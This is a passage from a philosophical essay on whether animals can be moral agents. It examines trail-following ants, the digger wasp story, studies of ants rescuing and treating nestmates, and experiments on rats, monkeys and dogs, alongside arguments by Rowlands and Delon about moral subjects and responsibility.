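A heart with an irregular beat fails in a similar way. A cardiologist can say that it isn't doing what hearts are for, but the heart can't notice that anything is wrong. We can call this functional error. It depends on what a part or a behaviour is for, and it can occur without the creature knowing.

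The same behaviour can also be correct by the steering rule and a mistake by the function of trail-following, or the reverse. Suppose one ant in the mill wobbles to the side, loses the scent and happens to wander home. It has departed from the steering rule but done what trail-following is for, while the ants that kept to the rule will die. If the ant had a standard of its own, either leaving the trail or staying on it would be a mistake from its point of view, but nothing in the idealised ant makes either one a mistake for it.

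A real garden ant is a harder case. After taking a wrong turn and then finding food, it deposits more pheromone than usual, so it may register that something went wrong, or only that the food wasn't where it expected. Someone who expects a shop to be open and finds it closed has predicted wrongly, but she hasn't done anything she shouldn't have.

### The general argument

The case against the idealised ant applies to any sensing-and-following system, since no such system represents why its response is called for:

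1. To be answerable for an act, a being must be able to take a complaint about it as a reason why it shouldn't have done it.
2. To do that, it must be able to treat its own act as a mistake.
3. It can treat its act as a mistake only if it represents, in some form, what the act is for or what requires it.
4. A sensing-and-following system doesn't represent this.
5. So it can't treat its own act as a mistake.
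6. So it isn't answerable for what it does, and isn't a moral agent.

The third premise is the most doubtful. A singer may wince at a wrong note without being able to say what was wrong with it, but she winces because she knows how the tune goes, so her reaction doesn't show that a feeling alone is enough. Her knowledge represents what her singing is supposed to match, even though it isn't like a sentence. De Waal's templates could do the same for an animal if there were good evidence that it applied them to its own behaviour.

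A thermostat set to 20 degrees turns on the heating when the room falls to 18, so one might say that it represents how warm the room ought to be. If someone puts a candle beside it, the thermostat turns the heating off and the room gets cold. The owner can see that turning the heating off was a mistake, but the thermostat has no way to treat it as one, because its setting is a standard for the temperature at its sensor, not for its own switching.

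A simple line-following robot has two light sensors and steers towards whichever is over the darker patch of floor, much as an ant compares the scent at its two antennae. If someone lays the black tape in a ring, the robot will go round until its battery runs out. An engineer could make it stop and flash "error" after three laps, but the word would mean something only to the engineer, because the robot would not understand what following the line was for.

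The idealised ant fails for the same reason. It responds to the scent but doesn't represent food, home or hungry nestmates as the point of following it. Free choice isn't a premise of the argument, so adding random variation to the ant's path or a second route wouldn't affect the conclusion.

The argument is less conclusive about real ants. The fourth premise is true of the idealised ant by definition, but for a garden ant it is a claim about the ant's nervous system. An ant that remembers where the sugar was may represent food as the goal of its walk. It would still need some way of treating its own route as mistaken, and more than that to understand a complaint made on behalf of another ant.

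### The digger wasp that repeats itself

People often deny that insects follow rules on the simpler ground that their behaviour is too rigid. The usual example is the digger wasp *Sphex*. The wasp drags a paralysed cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance, goes in to inspect, comes out and pulls the cricket inside. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is in the burrow, she drags it back to the entrance and inspects again. One wasp reportedly did this forty times. Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for such mindless routines, and Daniel Dennett used it to describe the fear that human free will might be an illusion of the same kind.

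In *The Sphex story*, Keijzer (2013) traces the story to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who published it in 1879. Fabre reported a wasp that repeated the routine forty times, but also that wasps of the same species in another colony gave it up and dragged the cricket straight in, one of them after two or three trials. Dennett and Hofstadter took the story from Dean Wooldridge, an engineer who wrote about the brain. Wooldridge's likely source described an American *Sphex* that broke out of the routine, but he left this out.

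Later studies also gave mixed results:

| Who tested the wasps | What happened |
|---|---|
| George and Elizabeth Peckham, around 1900 | One wasp broke the routine on each of three days, after four to seven removals |
| Gerard Baerends, 1941 | Wasps of another genus repeated it up to 20 times, then stopped |
| Walter Teschner, 1959 | Wasps of a related species repeated it no more than three or four times |
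| Jane Brockmann, 1985 | Of 31 wasps, 12 repeated it all 15 times and 10 broke out of it |

Brockmann's other nine wasps gave up looking for the prey or didn't finish for other reasons. The repetition may also be useful, because some wasps need to enter the burrow to turn round, and Brockmann thought prey could get stuck if a wasp pulled it in backwards. Keijzer concludes that wasp behaviour is neither completely fixed nor completely variable.

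So rigidity is a poor reason for denying that wasps follow rules. Many wasps aren't rigid in the way the story requires, and it would be a poor reason even if they were. A woman with a compulsion to check that the stove is off may go back forty times, more often than most of the wasps repeated their inspections, but she knows that the last thirty-nine visits were pointless. She has a standard by which her own behaviour is mistaken, even though she can't stop. A wasp that pulls the cricket straight in on the fifth trial is more flexible than she is, but the inspection routine may just have worn off with repetition, so the change doesn't show that the wasp regards the earlier inspections as mistakes.

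The best evidence that a wasp can do more comes from one of Teschner's wasps, which had dug her burrow on a steep slope. Six times she let go of her caterpillar to turn round and failed to grab it again quickly enough. On the seventh attempt she gripped it by the middle, dragged it above the entrance and held it back with her legs while she turned. She may have registered that her method was failing and found another. This is a single observation, and trial and error might explain it, but it counts against the fourth premise being true of every insect.

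### Are people just more complicated?

One might object that people are sensing-and-following systems too, just with many more signals and rules. The driver's brain detects red light and moves her foot. If a complaint makes her feel guilty, the complaint is another signal and the guilt another response. Wooldridge drew a similar conclusion from the wasp. He thought its routine resembled a computer subroutine, and he hoped to explain human intelligence mechanically as well.

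Much of this may be true. The general argument allows that people are only physical systems, and a complete account of the driver's brain might mention only signals and responses. But the argument depends on what a system can do, not on what it is made of or how many parts it has. A thermostat with a thousand sensors still couldn't treat its own switching as a mistake. But if a person writes 13 after 10 and a friend objects, she can see that she meant to add two and cross out the 13, or explain that she was following a different rule.

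A better version of the objection is that this ability must have grown out of simpler ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a theory on which people's sense of what they should do comes from the brain's general tendency to reduce errors in its predictions. When people do what others expect, those others become easier to predict, so people come to feel that they should do it. If the theory is right, an ant that registers unexpected outcomes already has one of the ingredients. But explaining how people came to have the ability doesn't show that they lack it, and having one ingredient isn't enough for an animal to have the ability.

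This reply places the difference in what a system can do, so there may be no sharp line between following a signal and following a rule. A toddler who says "uh-oh" when she puts a block in the wrong hole may be partway between the two. Anyone who gives this reply must also accept that an insect or a robot would be following a rule if it really could treat its own acts as mistakes.

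## Ants that rescue, treat wounds and signal their own infection

Ants of some species dig out trapped nestmates, carry injured ones home and treat their wounds. In one species, a fatally infected pupa can produce chemicals that lead workers to kill it. People who made sacrifices like these would deserve praise, so these behaviours are a harder test than trail-following for the view that ants aren't moral agents. Whether they count against that view depends on what triggers each behaviour and whether the behaviour changes when the other ant's need changes.

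### Freeing a trapped nestmate

In *Ants, Cataglyphis cursor, Use Precisely Directed Rescue Behavior to Free Entrapped Relatives*, Nowbahari, Scohier and colleagues (2009) tied an ant to a piece of filter paper with a nylon thread looped round its waist. They put five of its nestmates inside a small ring on the sand and let them settle for a minute or two. Then they buried the paper in the middle of the ring, leaving the trapped ant's head and thorax above the surface, and filmed the ants for seven minutes.

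In other tests the snare held an ant from another colony, an ant of another species, a young cricket, a nestmate chilled until it stopped moving, or nothing at all. The researchers ran nine tests of each kind. The ants tried to free the active nestmate in all nine tests and made no rescue attempt in the other 45. They attacked the foreign ants and the crickets, and ignored the chilled nestmate and the empty snare.

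Rescuers dug away the sand, pulled the victim's legs but never its delicate antennae, and bit the thread that held it. A chemical call for help could make ants dig and pull near its source, but Nowbahari and her co-authors find it hard to see how it could guide them to the thread. *Do They Know What They Are Doing?*, a paper on red wood ants, describes many experiments as strong evidence that rescuers identify exactly what is holding the victim. They may, but they might also bite anything stiff that they uncover beside a calling nestmate. Placing a second, loose thread next to the victim would help to settle this, because ants that recognised the restraint should mostly bite the tight one.

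The chilled nestmate matters more for ethics, because the snare held it just as firmly but it got no help. The researchers infer that rescue depends on something an active victim produces, probably a pheromone with a component unique to the colony. The review *O Sister, Where Art Thou?* reports that buried leaf-cutting ants instead attract diggers by making a sound, while *Solenopsis geminata* workers dig mainly in response to carbon dioxide from the victim's body.

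Help also varies with the victim's job. In *Division of Labor Regulates Precision Rescue Behavior in Sand-Dwelling Cataglyphis cursor Ants*, Nowbahari, Hollis and Durand (2012) compared foragers, nurses and inactive ants. They found that foragers gave and received the most help, even though an inactive ant in a snare is just as trapped as a forager.

These rescuers come closer to meeting the choice condition than an ant that only follows scent, because they change what they do as they uncover the snare. They may detect that something is holding a nestmate, but the comprehension condition requires them to recognise that being held is bad for it.

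### Carrying the injured home

*Megaponera analis*, an African ant, hunts termites in columns of several hundred. Termite soldiers bite off the ants' legs or cling to them, and after the fight other ants carry the injured home. Frank, Schmitt and colleagues (2017), in *Saving the injured*, watched 420 raids in Ivory Coast. They made 60 of the carried ants walk home alone, and 19 died on the way, mostly because spiders caught them. Of 20 healthy ants that walked home alone, two died.

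The researchers then placed different ants in front of a returning column, 20 times for each kind.

| Ant in front of the column | Typical response |
|---|---|
| Injured nestmate | Picked it up or carried it home |
| Healthy nestmate | Ignored it |
| Dead nestmate | Ignored it or removed it |
| Injured ant from another colony | Attacked it and removed it |
| Healthy nestmate with gland contents on it | Picked it up or carried it home |
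| Dead nestmate with gland contents on it | Picked it up or carried it home |

The gland is in the ant's jaws, and two of its chemicals, dimethyl disulfide and dimethyl trisulfide, trigger the rescue. Neither the healthy ant nor the dead one needed to be carried, so the helpers responded to the signal, not to a need. The response also depends on context, because ants on their way out to hunt ignored injured nestmates. Frank and his co-authors suggest that injuries are so rare on the way out that the ants never evolved a response to them.

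Frank, Wehrhahn and Linsenmair (2018), in *Wound treatment and selective help in a termite-hunting ant*, report that helpers leave behind ants that have lost five limbs. They found that the injured ant's own lack of response determines this outcome. This resembles triage, but in triage a medic judges who can still benefit and treats them first, whereas here the helper makes no such decision. The researchers also found that lightly injured ants behaved "more injured" when nestmates were near. This looks like faking, though it could just be part of how an injured ant calls for help.

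Retrieval satisfies only the signal reading of the comprehension condition. A helper carries whatever smells right, provided that the column is going home.

### Treating infected wounds

Back in the nest, workers lick the wounds of injured *Megaponera* ants and sometimes add antimicrobial secretions from the metapleural gland, at the back of the thorax. Frank, Kesner and colleagues (2023) tested whether this treatment depends on infection by cutting ants' legs and putting bacteria on some of the wounds (*Targeted treatment of injured nestmates with antimicrobial compounds in an ant society*). Of the infected ants kept alone, 93% died within 36 hours, compared with 8% of those kept with nestmates.

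The team filmed six infected and six uninfected ants for a day. Workers used the secretions in 43 of 411 treatments, and used them more often on infected wounds between 10 and 12 hours after the injury, when untreated ants start to die. In a separate experiment, the researchers blocked the gland openings of every ant in some groups. All the infected ants in those groups died, compared with 33% of the infected ants in groups with open glands.

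Workers probably recognise infection from hydrocarbons on the injured ant's surface, which differ between infected and uninfected ants 11 hours after the injury. The evidence so far is only a correlation. A stronger test would be to put the hydrocarbons of an infected ant on an ant with a clean wound.

Wound treatment is better evidence of comprehension than retrieval is, because the workers adjust it to the state of the wound over several hours. By the low standard that Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller set for detection, the workers detect infection, which endangers the patient. So they could satisfy the feature reading. But an insulin pump also adjusts its dose to the patient's needs without being concerned about anyone, so we can't tell from the treatment experiments whether the workers are concerned about the ants they treat.

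### Amputating legs

Florida carpenter ants (*Camponotus floridanus*), which have no metapleural gland, treat some leg wounds by biting off the whole leg. In *Wound-dependent leg amputations to combat infections in an ant society*, Frank, Buffat and colleagues (2024) describe this as the first known case of a non-human animal amputating a limb to help another animal.

Whether nestmates amputate depends on where the wound is. When the cut was in the femur, the upper part of the leg, they amputated 13 of 17 legs with clean wounds and 21 of 24 with infected ones. They amputated none of the 33 legs cut in the tibia, further down. Among the ants with infected femur wounds, all 21 that lost the leg survived and the three that kept it died.

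Ants amputate legs wounded at the femur but not at the tibia, which matches where amputation works. Amputation an hour after infection saved ants with femur wounds but not ants with tibia wounds, apparently because bacteria spread faster from the tibia. The muscles that pump blood through the leg are mostly in the femur, so a wound there slows the flow. Nestmates need at least 40 minutes to bite off a leg, which is too long to stop an infection from a tibia wound. Instead, they lick tibia wounds for about twice as long as femur wounds.

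The ants could choose the right treatment by following a rule such as "bite off the leg if the wound is in the femur", without understanding, as a surgeon would, why the two wounds need different treatment. Natural selection could favour that rule because colonies that followed it lost fewer workers, even if no ant knew about bacteria or blood flow. Frank and his co-authors call the amputations "purposeful", but their results show only that amputation has a useful function.

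The ants were also about as likely to amputate a leg with a clean wound as one with an infected wound. So they adjust their treatment to the position of the wound but not to infection, probably because nearly every wound gets infected in the wild. "Cut first, Ask Questions Later" is the University of Würzburg's summary of a later study of a related species, *Camponotus maculatus*.

Ants that changed their treatment because it wasn't working would be better evidence of understanding. An ant that went back to a nestmate, found it getting worse and tried something else might be responding to its earlier act as a mistake. Using more secretion on a worsening wound isn't enough, since the ant may only be responding to a change in the wound's smell.

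### Pupae that signal for their own destruction

Workers of the invasive garden ant *Lasius neglectus* kill pupae that have a deadly fungal infection. They tear open the cocoon, then bite and disinfect the pupa before the fungus can spread. In *Altruistic disease signalling in ant colonies*, Dawson, Hoenigsberger and colleagues (2025) asked whether the pupa merely smells sick or actively signals its infection.

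They kept infected and healthy pupae either alone or with two workers. Only infected worker pupae kept with workers produced more of two hydrocarbons. If the smell were just a by-product of infection, infected pupae should have produced it even when alone. Workers rub their own chemicals onto pupae, so the team had fed the workers sugar containing a heavy form of carbon so that it could subtract the workers' contribution. Immune genes were more active in all infected pupae, with or without workers, so the immune response can't explain the difference by itself.

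The team also put extracts from signalling pupae on healthy ones. Workers opened the cocoons of these pupae more often than cocoons treated with a control extract, although for worker pupae the result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.0496, one-sided test). Like the harvester ants that carried live nestmates to the refuse pile, these workers responded to the chemicals even though the nestmates were healthy.

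Queen pupae didn't signal. They fought the fungus better than worker pupae did, and the amount in their bodies fell by almost two-thirds from its peak. Dawson and her co-authors conclude that pupae signal only when they are failing to control the infection. This fits the difference between queens and workers, but among the infected worker pupae the amount of fungus did not predict the strength of the signal, so the evidence about when pupae signal is weaker than the evidence that they do.

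The infected pupa may not be acting in Himma's sense, which requires a state of mind to cause the behaviour, as when a soldier chooses to reveal a fatal infection so that comrades can shoot him before it spreads. The chemicals the pupa produces depend on the company it is in, much as a person's mouth waters when there is food nearby. The researchers compare the pupa to an infected cell that alerts the immune system, and nobody gives a cell moral credit for doing that.

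### Two kinds of altruism

Dawson and her co-authors call the pupae's signalling altruistic. But Erik Frank told Reuters of the *Megaponera* research, "This is not an altruistic behavior", and added that the ants don't help out of the goodness of their hearts (Dunham 2017, *Ants march into battle and rescue their wounded comrades*). The two statements are compatible because "altruistic" has two meanings.

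The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes biological altruism, which raises another individual's reproductive success and may lower one's own, from psychological altruism, which is helping out of concern for the other. A mother who feeds her baby out of love is a psychological altruist but not a biological one, since the baby carries her genes into the next generation. The pupa may be a biological altruist even if it has no motives.

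Biologists explain most biological altruism among ants by kin selection. Relatives share genes, so a gene that makes its bearer help relatives can spread even if the bearer loses by it. William Hamilton's rule, from 1964, says that this happens when:

r × b > c

Here r is the relatedness between helper and beneficiary, b is the beneficiary's gain in reproductive success, and c is the helper's loss. Suppose a pupa's death adds 2 units to its relatives' reproductive success, and r is 0.25. Then r × b is 0.5. The pupa is dying and would never have had offspring, so c is close to zero. Selection favours the signal because r × b is greater than c. Nests of this species contain several queens, which probably makes r lower than in a family with one queen, but a small r is enough when c is almost zero.

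It isn't obvious that helping puts a *Megaponera* ant at a disadvantage. *Transcriptional predictors of rescue behaviour in ants* includes a disadvantage or risk to the helper in its definition of rescue. But Frank and colleagues left any disadvantage to the helper out of their model because most ants return to the nest carrying nothing. They estimate that rescue allows a colony to be 28.7% larger. This is partly an extrapolation, since the only group they could measure directly, ants that had lost limbs, accounted for a gain of 6%.

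Kin selection explains why helping spread among ants, but not what goes on in an ant that helps. Helping would have spread whether ants did it because of a reflex, an attraction to a smell or real concern. So the fact that helping benefits their genes doesn't show that ants don't care about each other, just as it doesn't show that human parents don't care about their children.

*Megaponera* helpers also picked up healthy and dead ants carrying the chemicals that trigger rescue. This is better evidence that the helpers lack concern than the fact that the trigger is chemical. In a summary of the 2017 research for TheScienceBreaker, Frank contrasts the ants' chemical communication with empathy, but a baby's cry is only sound, and it can still move a parent to pity.

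*Megaponera* ants are unlikely to be helping in order to get rid of an unpleasant smell, the way a father might go to a crying baby because he wants quiet. A helper that carries an injured ant home keeps the smell right next to itself. But the helper could be attracted to the smell, so even if it isn't trying to escape the smell, that doesn't show it is concerned for the injured ant.

### Policing egg-laying workers

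In many ants, bees and wasps, workers can't mate but can still lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. Other workers often eat these eggs or attack the worker that laid them, which biologists call policing. Lorini and colleagues quote the philosopher Rachel Powell, who wrote in 2023 that "several types of norms are ostensibly policed in insect societies". They add that some insects try to evade the policing.

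Powell's claim is stronger than the one about ant traffic, because nestmates react to the offence. Policing also fits Westra and colleagues' definition of a normative regularity, since social pressure maintains the pattern. If a norm is nothing more than a pattern maintained in this way, she is right.

Relatedness explains much of the policing in honeybees, the best-studied case. In 1989, Francis Ratnieks and Kirk Visscher found that honeybee workers removed far more worker-laid eggs than queen-laid ones. A worker's relatedness to the queen's sons is 0.25. If the queen has mated with k males who fathered equal shares of the workers, her average relatedness to other workers' sons is:

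1/8 + 1/(4k)

If the queen has mated with one male, a worker's relatedness to her sisters' sons is 0.375, so her genes do better if her sisters have sons than if the queen does. The figure falls to 0.25 with two mates and 0.15 with ten. Honeybee queens usually mate with ten or more males, so selection favours workers that remove each other's eggs. This policing also occurs in some species whose queens mate only once, where it may save the colony wasted effort.

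As with altruism, this explanation leaves the workers' psychology open. An experiment on the ant *Aphaenogaster cockerelli* gives more direct evidence about it. In 2009, Adrian Smith, Bert Hölldobler and Jürgen Liebig applied a synthetic hydrocarbon typical of fertile ants to workers that weren't reproducing. In colonies with a queen, nestmates attacked the treated workers, even though these workers had done nothing wrong.

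People punish the innocent too, but someone who punishes a person for theft can learn that the accused was elsewhere and apologise. The ants' attacks depended on a chemical, and nothing in the experiment suggests that they attacked the worker for what it had done. An ant sensitive to the chemical can limit egg-laying without any idea of an offence. Powell herself describes police workers as using biochemical cues and "context-sensitive fixed patterns of action". So policing may well enforce norms in her sense, but it isn't evidence that any ant can hold another answerable.

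### Could the colony be the agent?

Powell's claim is about superorganisms, colonies whose members work so closely together that biologists compare them to a single body. Perhaps the colony is the moral agent and its ants are more like cells.

In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some groups of people, such as companies and courts, are agents in their own right. On their account, an agent needs states that represent how things are, states that motivate it to change things, and the capacity to act on both. They illustrate this with a simple robot that sets fallen cylinders upright.

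A colony of rock ants (*Temnothorax*) choosing a new nest seems to qualify:

1. Scouts inspect possible sites, and a scout that finds a good one starts recruiting sooner than a scout that finds a poor one.
2. It leads other ants there one at a time, and they inspect the site too.
3. When enough ants are at the site, the scouts start carrying the rest of the colony, which is much faster.

The number of ants at a site measures its quality without any single ant having to calculate it. Takao Sasaki and Stephen Pratt found in 2012 that colonies chose well among eight possible nests, whereas single ants did much worse with eight than with two. A colony's choice between food sources is weaker evidence that the colony is an agent, because colonies in the double-bridge experiment could get stuck on the longer branch. But agents can make mistakes, and garden-ant colonies do move to better food.

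List and Pettit set three further requirements for a group to be fit to be held responsible. It must face a morally significant choice, be able to understand and judge what is at stake, and control which option it takes. The second and third requirements correspond closely to comprehension and choice. A colony arguably has some control over where it lives, but nothing in nest choice suggests that it can judge an option right or wrong. It responds to features such as darkness and entrance size, and we have no reason to think it would respond to the harm that moving in would do to another colony.

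An ant colony could understand morality even though its ants don't, just as people understand it even though their neurons don't. But we would need evidence that a colony does. Such evidence is easy to find for companies. If a factory poisons a river, the people downstream can complain, and the directors can discuss the complaint and change what the company does. The company can do this partly because its directors understand what is wrong with poisoning people. An ant colony has no members who understand this, and no other known way of taking in a complaint.

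### What changes in the verdict on ants

The snare and wound-treatment experiments weaken the argument that ants aren't moral agents because they only follow a fixed rule. Real ants adjust their help to obstacles and infections, sometimes very effectively, so the case against their moral agency should rest mainly on a lack of comprehension. The experiments with chemicals on healthy ants strengthen the case that ants lack comprehension in retrieval and policing. They don't settle the question for wound treatment, because nobody has yet separated the infection from its smell in the same way. Amputation and the pupae's signals make little difference either way, because an ant can respond usefully to a wound or an infection without understanding why the response is useful.

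The most informative next experiment would test whether a *Megaponera* helper puts down a healthy nestmate once it has evidence that the nestmate can walk. In the 2017 experiments, helpers sometimes picked up an ant and dropped it again, but the researchers didn't test whether such evidence was the reason. If it were, the helper would be correcting a mistaken response to the signal. The harvester ants that kept carrying live nestmates to the refuse pile apparently couldn't do this.

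## Rats, monkeys, dogs and apes: animals that may meet the conditions in part

Some ants dig out a trapped nestmate, and a rat will open a door to free a trapped companion. The rat is a stronger candidate for moral agency because there is better evidence that its companion's distress affects how the rat feels. Rhesus monkeys have gone hungry when eating meant giving another monkey an electric shock, and dogs hold back when they play with a weaker partner. None of these animals can explain its reasons, so philosophers disagree about whether they choose and understand enough to be responsible for what they do, or only enough to act well or badly.

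### Rats that free a companion

In *Empathy and Pro-Social Behavior in Rats* (2011), Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal, Jean Decety and Peggy Mason housed rats in pairs, then shut one of each pair in a plastic tube. The other rat could open the tube's door from outside, but nobody had taught it how. Over 12 daily sessions, 23 of 30 rats learned to free their companion. In control tests, with an empty tube or a toy rat for example, only 5 of 40 learned to open the door. When a second tube held chocolate chips, the rats opened both tubes and typically shared the chocolate.

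The free rats may have opened the door for company rather than to help. Bartal and her co-authors tried to rule this out by letting the trapped rat escape into a separate arena, and the free rats still opened the door. But they had already learned to open it when that brought the two rats together, so they may have continued out of habit. Alan Silberberg and his colleagues defended the social-contact explanation in 2014 with an experiment in which rats learned to free a companion they could then join, but did not learn to free one when the door led to a separate chamber from the start.

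A 2015 experiment by Nobuya Sato and colleagues is harder to explain in this way. They put one rat in water, next to a dry compartment from which another rat could open a door to let it in. The second rat soon learned to do so, but didn't open the door for a rat that wasn't in distress. If it had only wanted company, it should have let in a dry rat too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, rats that had been in the water themselves learned faster, and rats that could choose between getting food and freeing another rat tended to free the other rat first. The wish for company may still play some part, since an alarmed rat might want company more than a calm one.

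In 2016 Bartal and her colleagues gave rats midazolam, a drug that reduces anxiety. These rats freed trapped companions less often than undrugged rats did, but still opened a tube to get chocolate, so the drug hadn't made them too sleepy or clumsy to open the door. Rats seem to help partly because the other rat's distress upsets them.

A rat can be upset by another's distress without wanting to relieve it. The free rat may want only to feel better itself, like the father who goes to a crying baby because he wants quiet. We could test this by giving the free rat a way out of the arena. If it usually escaped without freeing its companion, it would probably be acting to relieve its own distress. The experiments are therefore better evidence that rats meet the comprehension condition on the feature reading, on which the rat registers that its companion is in distress, than on the concern reading.

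### Monkeys that went hungry

Simoneau-Gilbert describes a 1964 experiment by Jules Masserman, Stanley Wechkin and William Terris in which a rhesus monkey could either operate a device that gave it food but painfully shocked another monkey, or leave the device alone and go hungry. Most of the monkeys left the device alone. One went without food for five days and another for twelve. Masserman and his colleagues reported that monkeys were more likely to refrain if they knew the other monkey or had felt the shocks themselves.

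These results bear on the choice condition more directly than the rat experiments do. Hunger is a strong motive, yet the monkeys stopped acting on it when the consequences for another monkey changed. In Fischer and Ravizza's terms, the process that produced their behaviour responded to at least one new reason. The garden ant that walks past poor food is less impressive, because it gets better food by doing so.

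The usual rival explanation is that the monkeys disliked the other monkey's reaction to the shock more than they disliked being hungry. That would count against concern but not against control, since someone who skips a meal to avoid an unpleasant noise still controls what they do. To test this explanation, an experimenter could give the monkeys a shutter that blocked the sight and sound of the other monkey. If a monkey closed the shutter and ate, it would have been avoiding the reaction, but if it left the food alone even with the shutter closed, that would be much better evidence of concern, provided that it understood the shocks were continuing.

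### Rules of play

Dogs that play together bite, growl and chase each other, but seldom end up fighting. In *A Practice-Focused Case for Animal Moral Agency*, Behdadi describes how they avoid it. A dog that wants to play makes a play bow, crouching on its front legs with its hindquarters raised. If its partner is looking away, the dog first gets its partner's attention by barking, pawing or bumping. During play, stronger dogs bite less hard than they could, and some roll onto their backs, which would be dangerous in a real fight.

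When a dog plays too roughly, its partner stops and cocks its head. If the dog keeps hurting others, or signals play and then attacks, other dogs may avoid it or chase it off. Dogs tolerate more from puppies. These patterns of play fit Westra and colleagues' definition of a normative regularity much better than ants' trail-following does, because other dogs' reactions help to maintain them.

Dogs need some control to hold back a bite, but their play is most interesting as possible evidence of comprehension. The general argument against sensing-and-following systems was that they can't treat their own acts as mistakes. Behdadi quotes an observation of two dogs, Jethro and Zeke, in which one seems to do this. When Jethro bit too hard and Zeke stopped playing, Jethro bowed, which the observer took as an apology.

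A dog that bows after biting a playmate may be apologizing, or may only want to resume play. Marc Bekoff reported in 1995 that young dogs, wolves and coyotes often bow just before or after bites that a partner could misread. But in 2016 Sarah-Elizabeth Byosiere and her colleagues found that adult dogs mostly bow after a pause in play, and concluded that bows restart play rather than clear up misunderstandings. Researchers could compare which dog bows after a hard bite, since an apology should come from the biter, whereas either dog might bow to restart play.

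Behdadi argues that dogs come to care about the rules of play for their own sake. If they only feared retaliation, a large dog should stop being careful with a small one that couldn't hurt it, but play rarely turns into fighting even when the partners differ greatly in size. This is good evidence that fear of being bitten isn't the whole explanation. But the small dog can still walk away, and the risk of losing a playmate may be enough to make the large dog careful.

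### Moral subjects

Some of these animals may be what Rowlands calls moral subjects, which act for moral reasons without being morally responsible for what they do. In one of his examples, a car hit a dog in Chile, and another dog went into the busy traffic and dragged it to the side of the road. Rowlands thinks the rescuer acted for a moral reason if it acted on the right kind of emotion, even if it didn't judge that the other dog's situation was bad.

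Delon (2024), in *Letting Animals Off the Hook*, sets out what makes an emotion the right kind. On Rowlands's account, an emotion is "morally laden" if:

1. it is about something, as fear of a snake is;
2. there is a moral claim that corresponds to it, such as "this creature's distress is bad";
3. the claim is true whenever the emotion is not misguided.

Rowlands calls this relation "tracking". The animal needn't be able to think the moral claim, just as a baby who is frightened by a lorry needn't be able to think that lorries are dangerous. To be a moral subject, an animal must be sensitive to what makes situations good or bad, and through a reliable mechanism, so one lucky rescue isn't enough. We must also be able to assess this sensitivity as getting things right or wrong.

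By this account, a rat is responding to something bad if it reliably feels distress at its companion's distress and frees it for that reason. Rowlands limits moral agency to beings that understand what they are doing, foresee the likely results and know how to evaluate them. But he rejects the argument that moral motives require the ability to scrutinise and control them, so he can count the rat as a moral subject however little it reflects.

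### Would this let in the ant?

Rowlands's criterion comes close to including some ants. A *Megaponera* ant that carries injured nestmates home is sensitive to something that looks bad for them. Its response comes from a reliable mechanism that can also go wrong, as it did when researchers put the chemicals that trigger rescue on healthy ants. If sensitivity meant only responding, the ant would be a moral subject by his criterion.

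Rowlands blocks this by requiring the sensitivity to take the form of an emotion that is about something. The idealised trail-following ant has no emotions, so it isn't a moral subject. We don't know whether real ants have emotions, and the rescue experiments measured only what the ants did. An experiment like the one with midazolam would be more relevant, particularly if a drug reduced an ant's rescuing without affecting its search for food.

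Responding to a chemical doesn't exclude the ant, because on Rowlands's account an emotion can be about whatever the signal normally indicates. If a *Megaponera* helper did feel something when it smelled an injured ant, then what it felt when picking up a healthy ant with the same smell would be like pity for an actor who only seems to be hurt, which is misplaced but still pity.

The injured ant's feelings also matter, because the claim "this creature's distress is bad" can't be true of an ant that is never in distress. If ants feel nothing, the helper has no emotion and the nestmate has no distress for an emotion to track. So under Rowlands's criterion, the verdict depends much more on whether ants feel anything than on how cleverly they rescue each other.

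### Less moral or more responsible

Delon argues that the category of moral subjects is unstable if a popular account of responsibility is correct. On this quality-of-will account, which goes back to the philosopher Peter Strawson, people are responsible for an act when it expresses goodwill, ill will or indifference. If someone steps on your hand, it hurts as much whether they slipped or did it out of contempt, but you resent them only in the second case.

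Many of these accounts require only de re concern, the kind Clara shows when she visits her neighbour because he is lonely. Delon's example is Grace, an elephant that tried to help the dying matriarch of another family and seemed distressed when she failed. If Grace acted out of concern for the matriarch, she showed goodwill, so she was responsible for what she did.

Rowlands must therefore either accept that Grace is responsible, which makes her a moral agent and the separate category unnecessary, or deny it and say that her concern falls short of the moral concern that makes people responsible. Delon concludes that such animals are either less moral or more responsible than Rowlands thinks.

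Arpaly, whose account of praise is one of the main quality-of-will accounts, thinks animals are less moral. She says a dog can't grasp or even track things like friendship or respect for persons, and that calling it vicious would be like calling it a philistine for not appreciating Mahler.

Borchert and Dewey disagree. They compare Angel, a woman who was badly burned while rescuing her children from a fire, with Scarlett, a cat that carried her five kittens out of a burning building. They think Scarlett deserves praise too, because the danger to her kittens is both why she went back and why saving them was right. They also doubt Arpaly's claim about friendship, given how dogs treat the people they live with, but their argument requires only that an animal can track another's pain.

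One could object that Borchert and Dewey are reading human motives into a cat. They reply that any behaviour has many possible explanations, and that we should prefer the one that makes the best sense of it, given what the animal can grasp. Using this method doesn't mean attributing reasons to every animal. Many male animals try to mate with anything that looks roughly like a female, whether it is alive, dead or a lure, and Borchert and Dewey accept that this may be instinct. They would presumably say the same of the harvester ants that carried live nestmates to the refuse pile.

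Choosing the most sensible explanation is a reasonable start, but it can't tell us whether a rat wants company or wants to help. Sato and colleagues learned more by offering rats a dry companion. Nobody has run a similar test on Scarlett, and Borchert and Dewey acknowledge that nobody witnessed her rescue. They use her to illustrate their argument, not to prove that cats are heroic.

Rowlands defends his category with the case of two ten-year-old boys in England who abducted and murdered a toddler, James Bulger, in 1993 and admitted that they had planned to kill a child. Rowlands thinks that their motives were plainly evil even though they were too young to be fully responsible. Delon answers that a court did convict them, and that if they weren't responsible, it is unclear whether their motives were evil or pathological.

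Delon finds a better solution in Gary Watson's distinction between two kinds of responsibility. An act is attributable to someone if it reflects well or badly on them, so that we can call them brave or cruel. They are accountable for it if others can reasonably demand different behaviour and respond when they don't get it. Delon at first suspected that such distinctions were ad hoc, but came to favour the view that animals can be responsible only in the first sense.

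This makes Rowlands's category largely defensible, because a moral subject can be understood as a being whose acts are attributable to it but which isn't accountable for them. There is also an independent reason to separate attributability from accountability, since an animal can show concern for a companion without being able to understand a complaint.

### Duane and Lola

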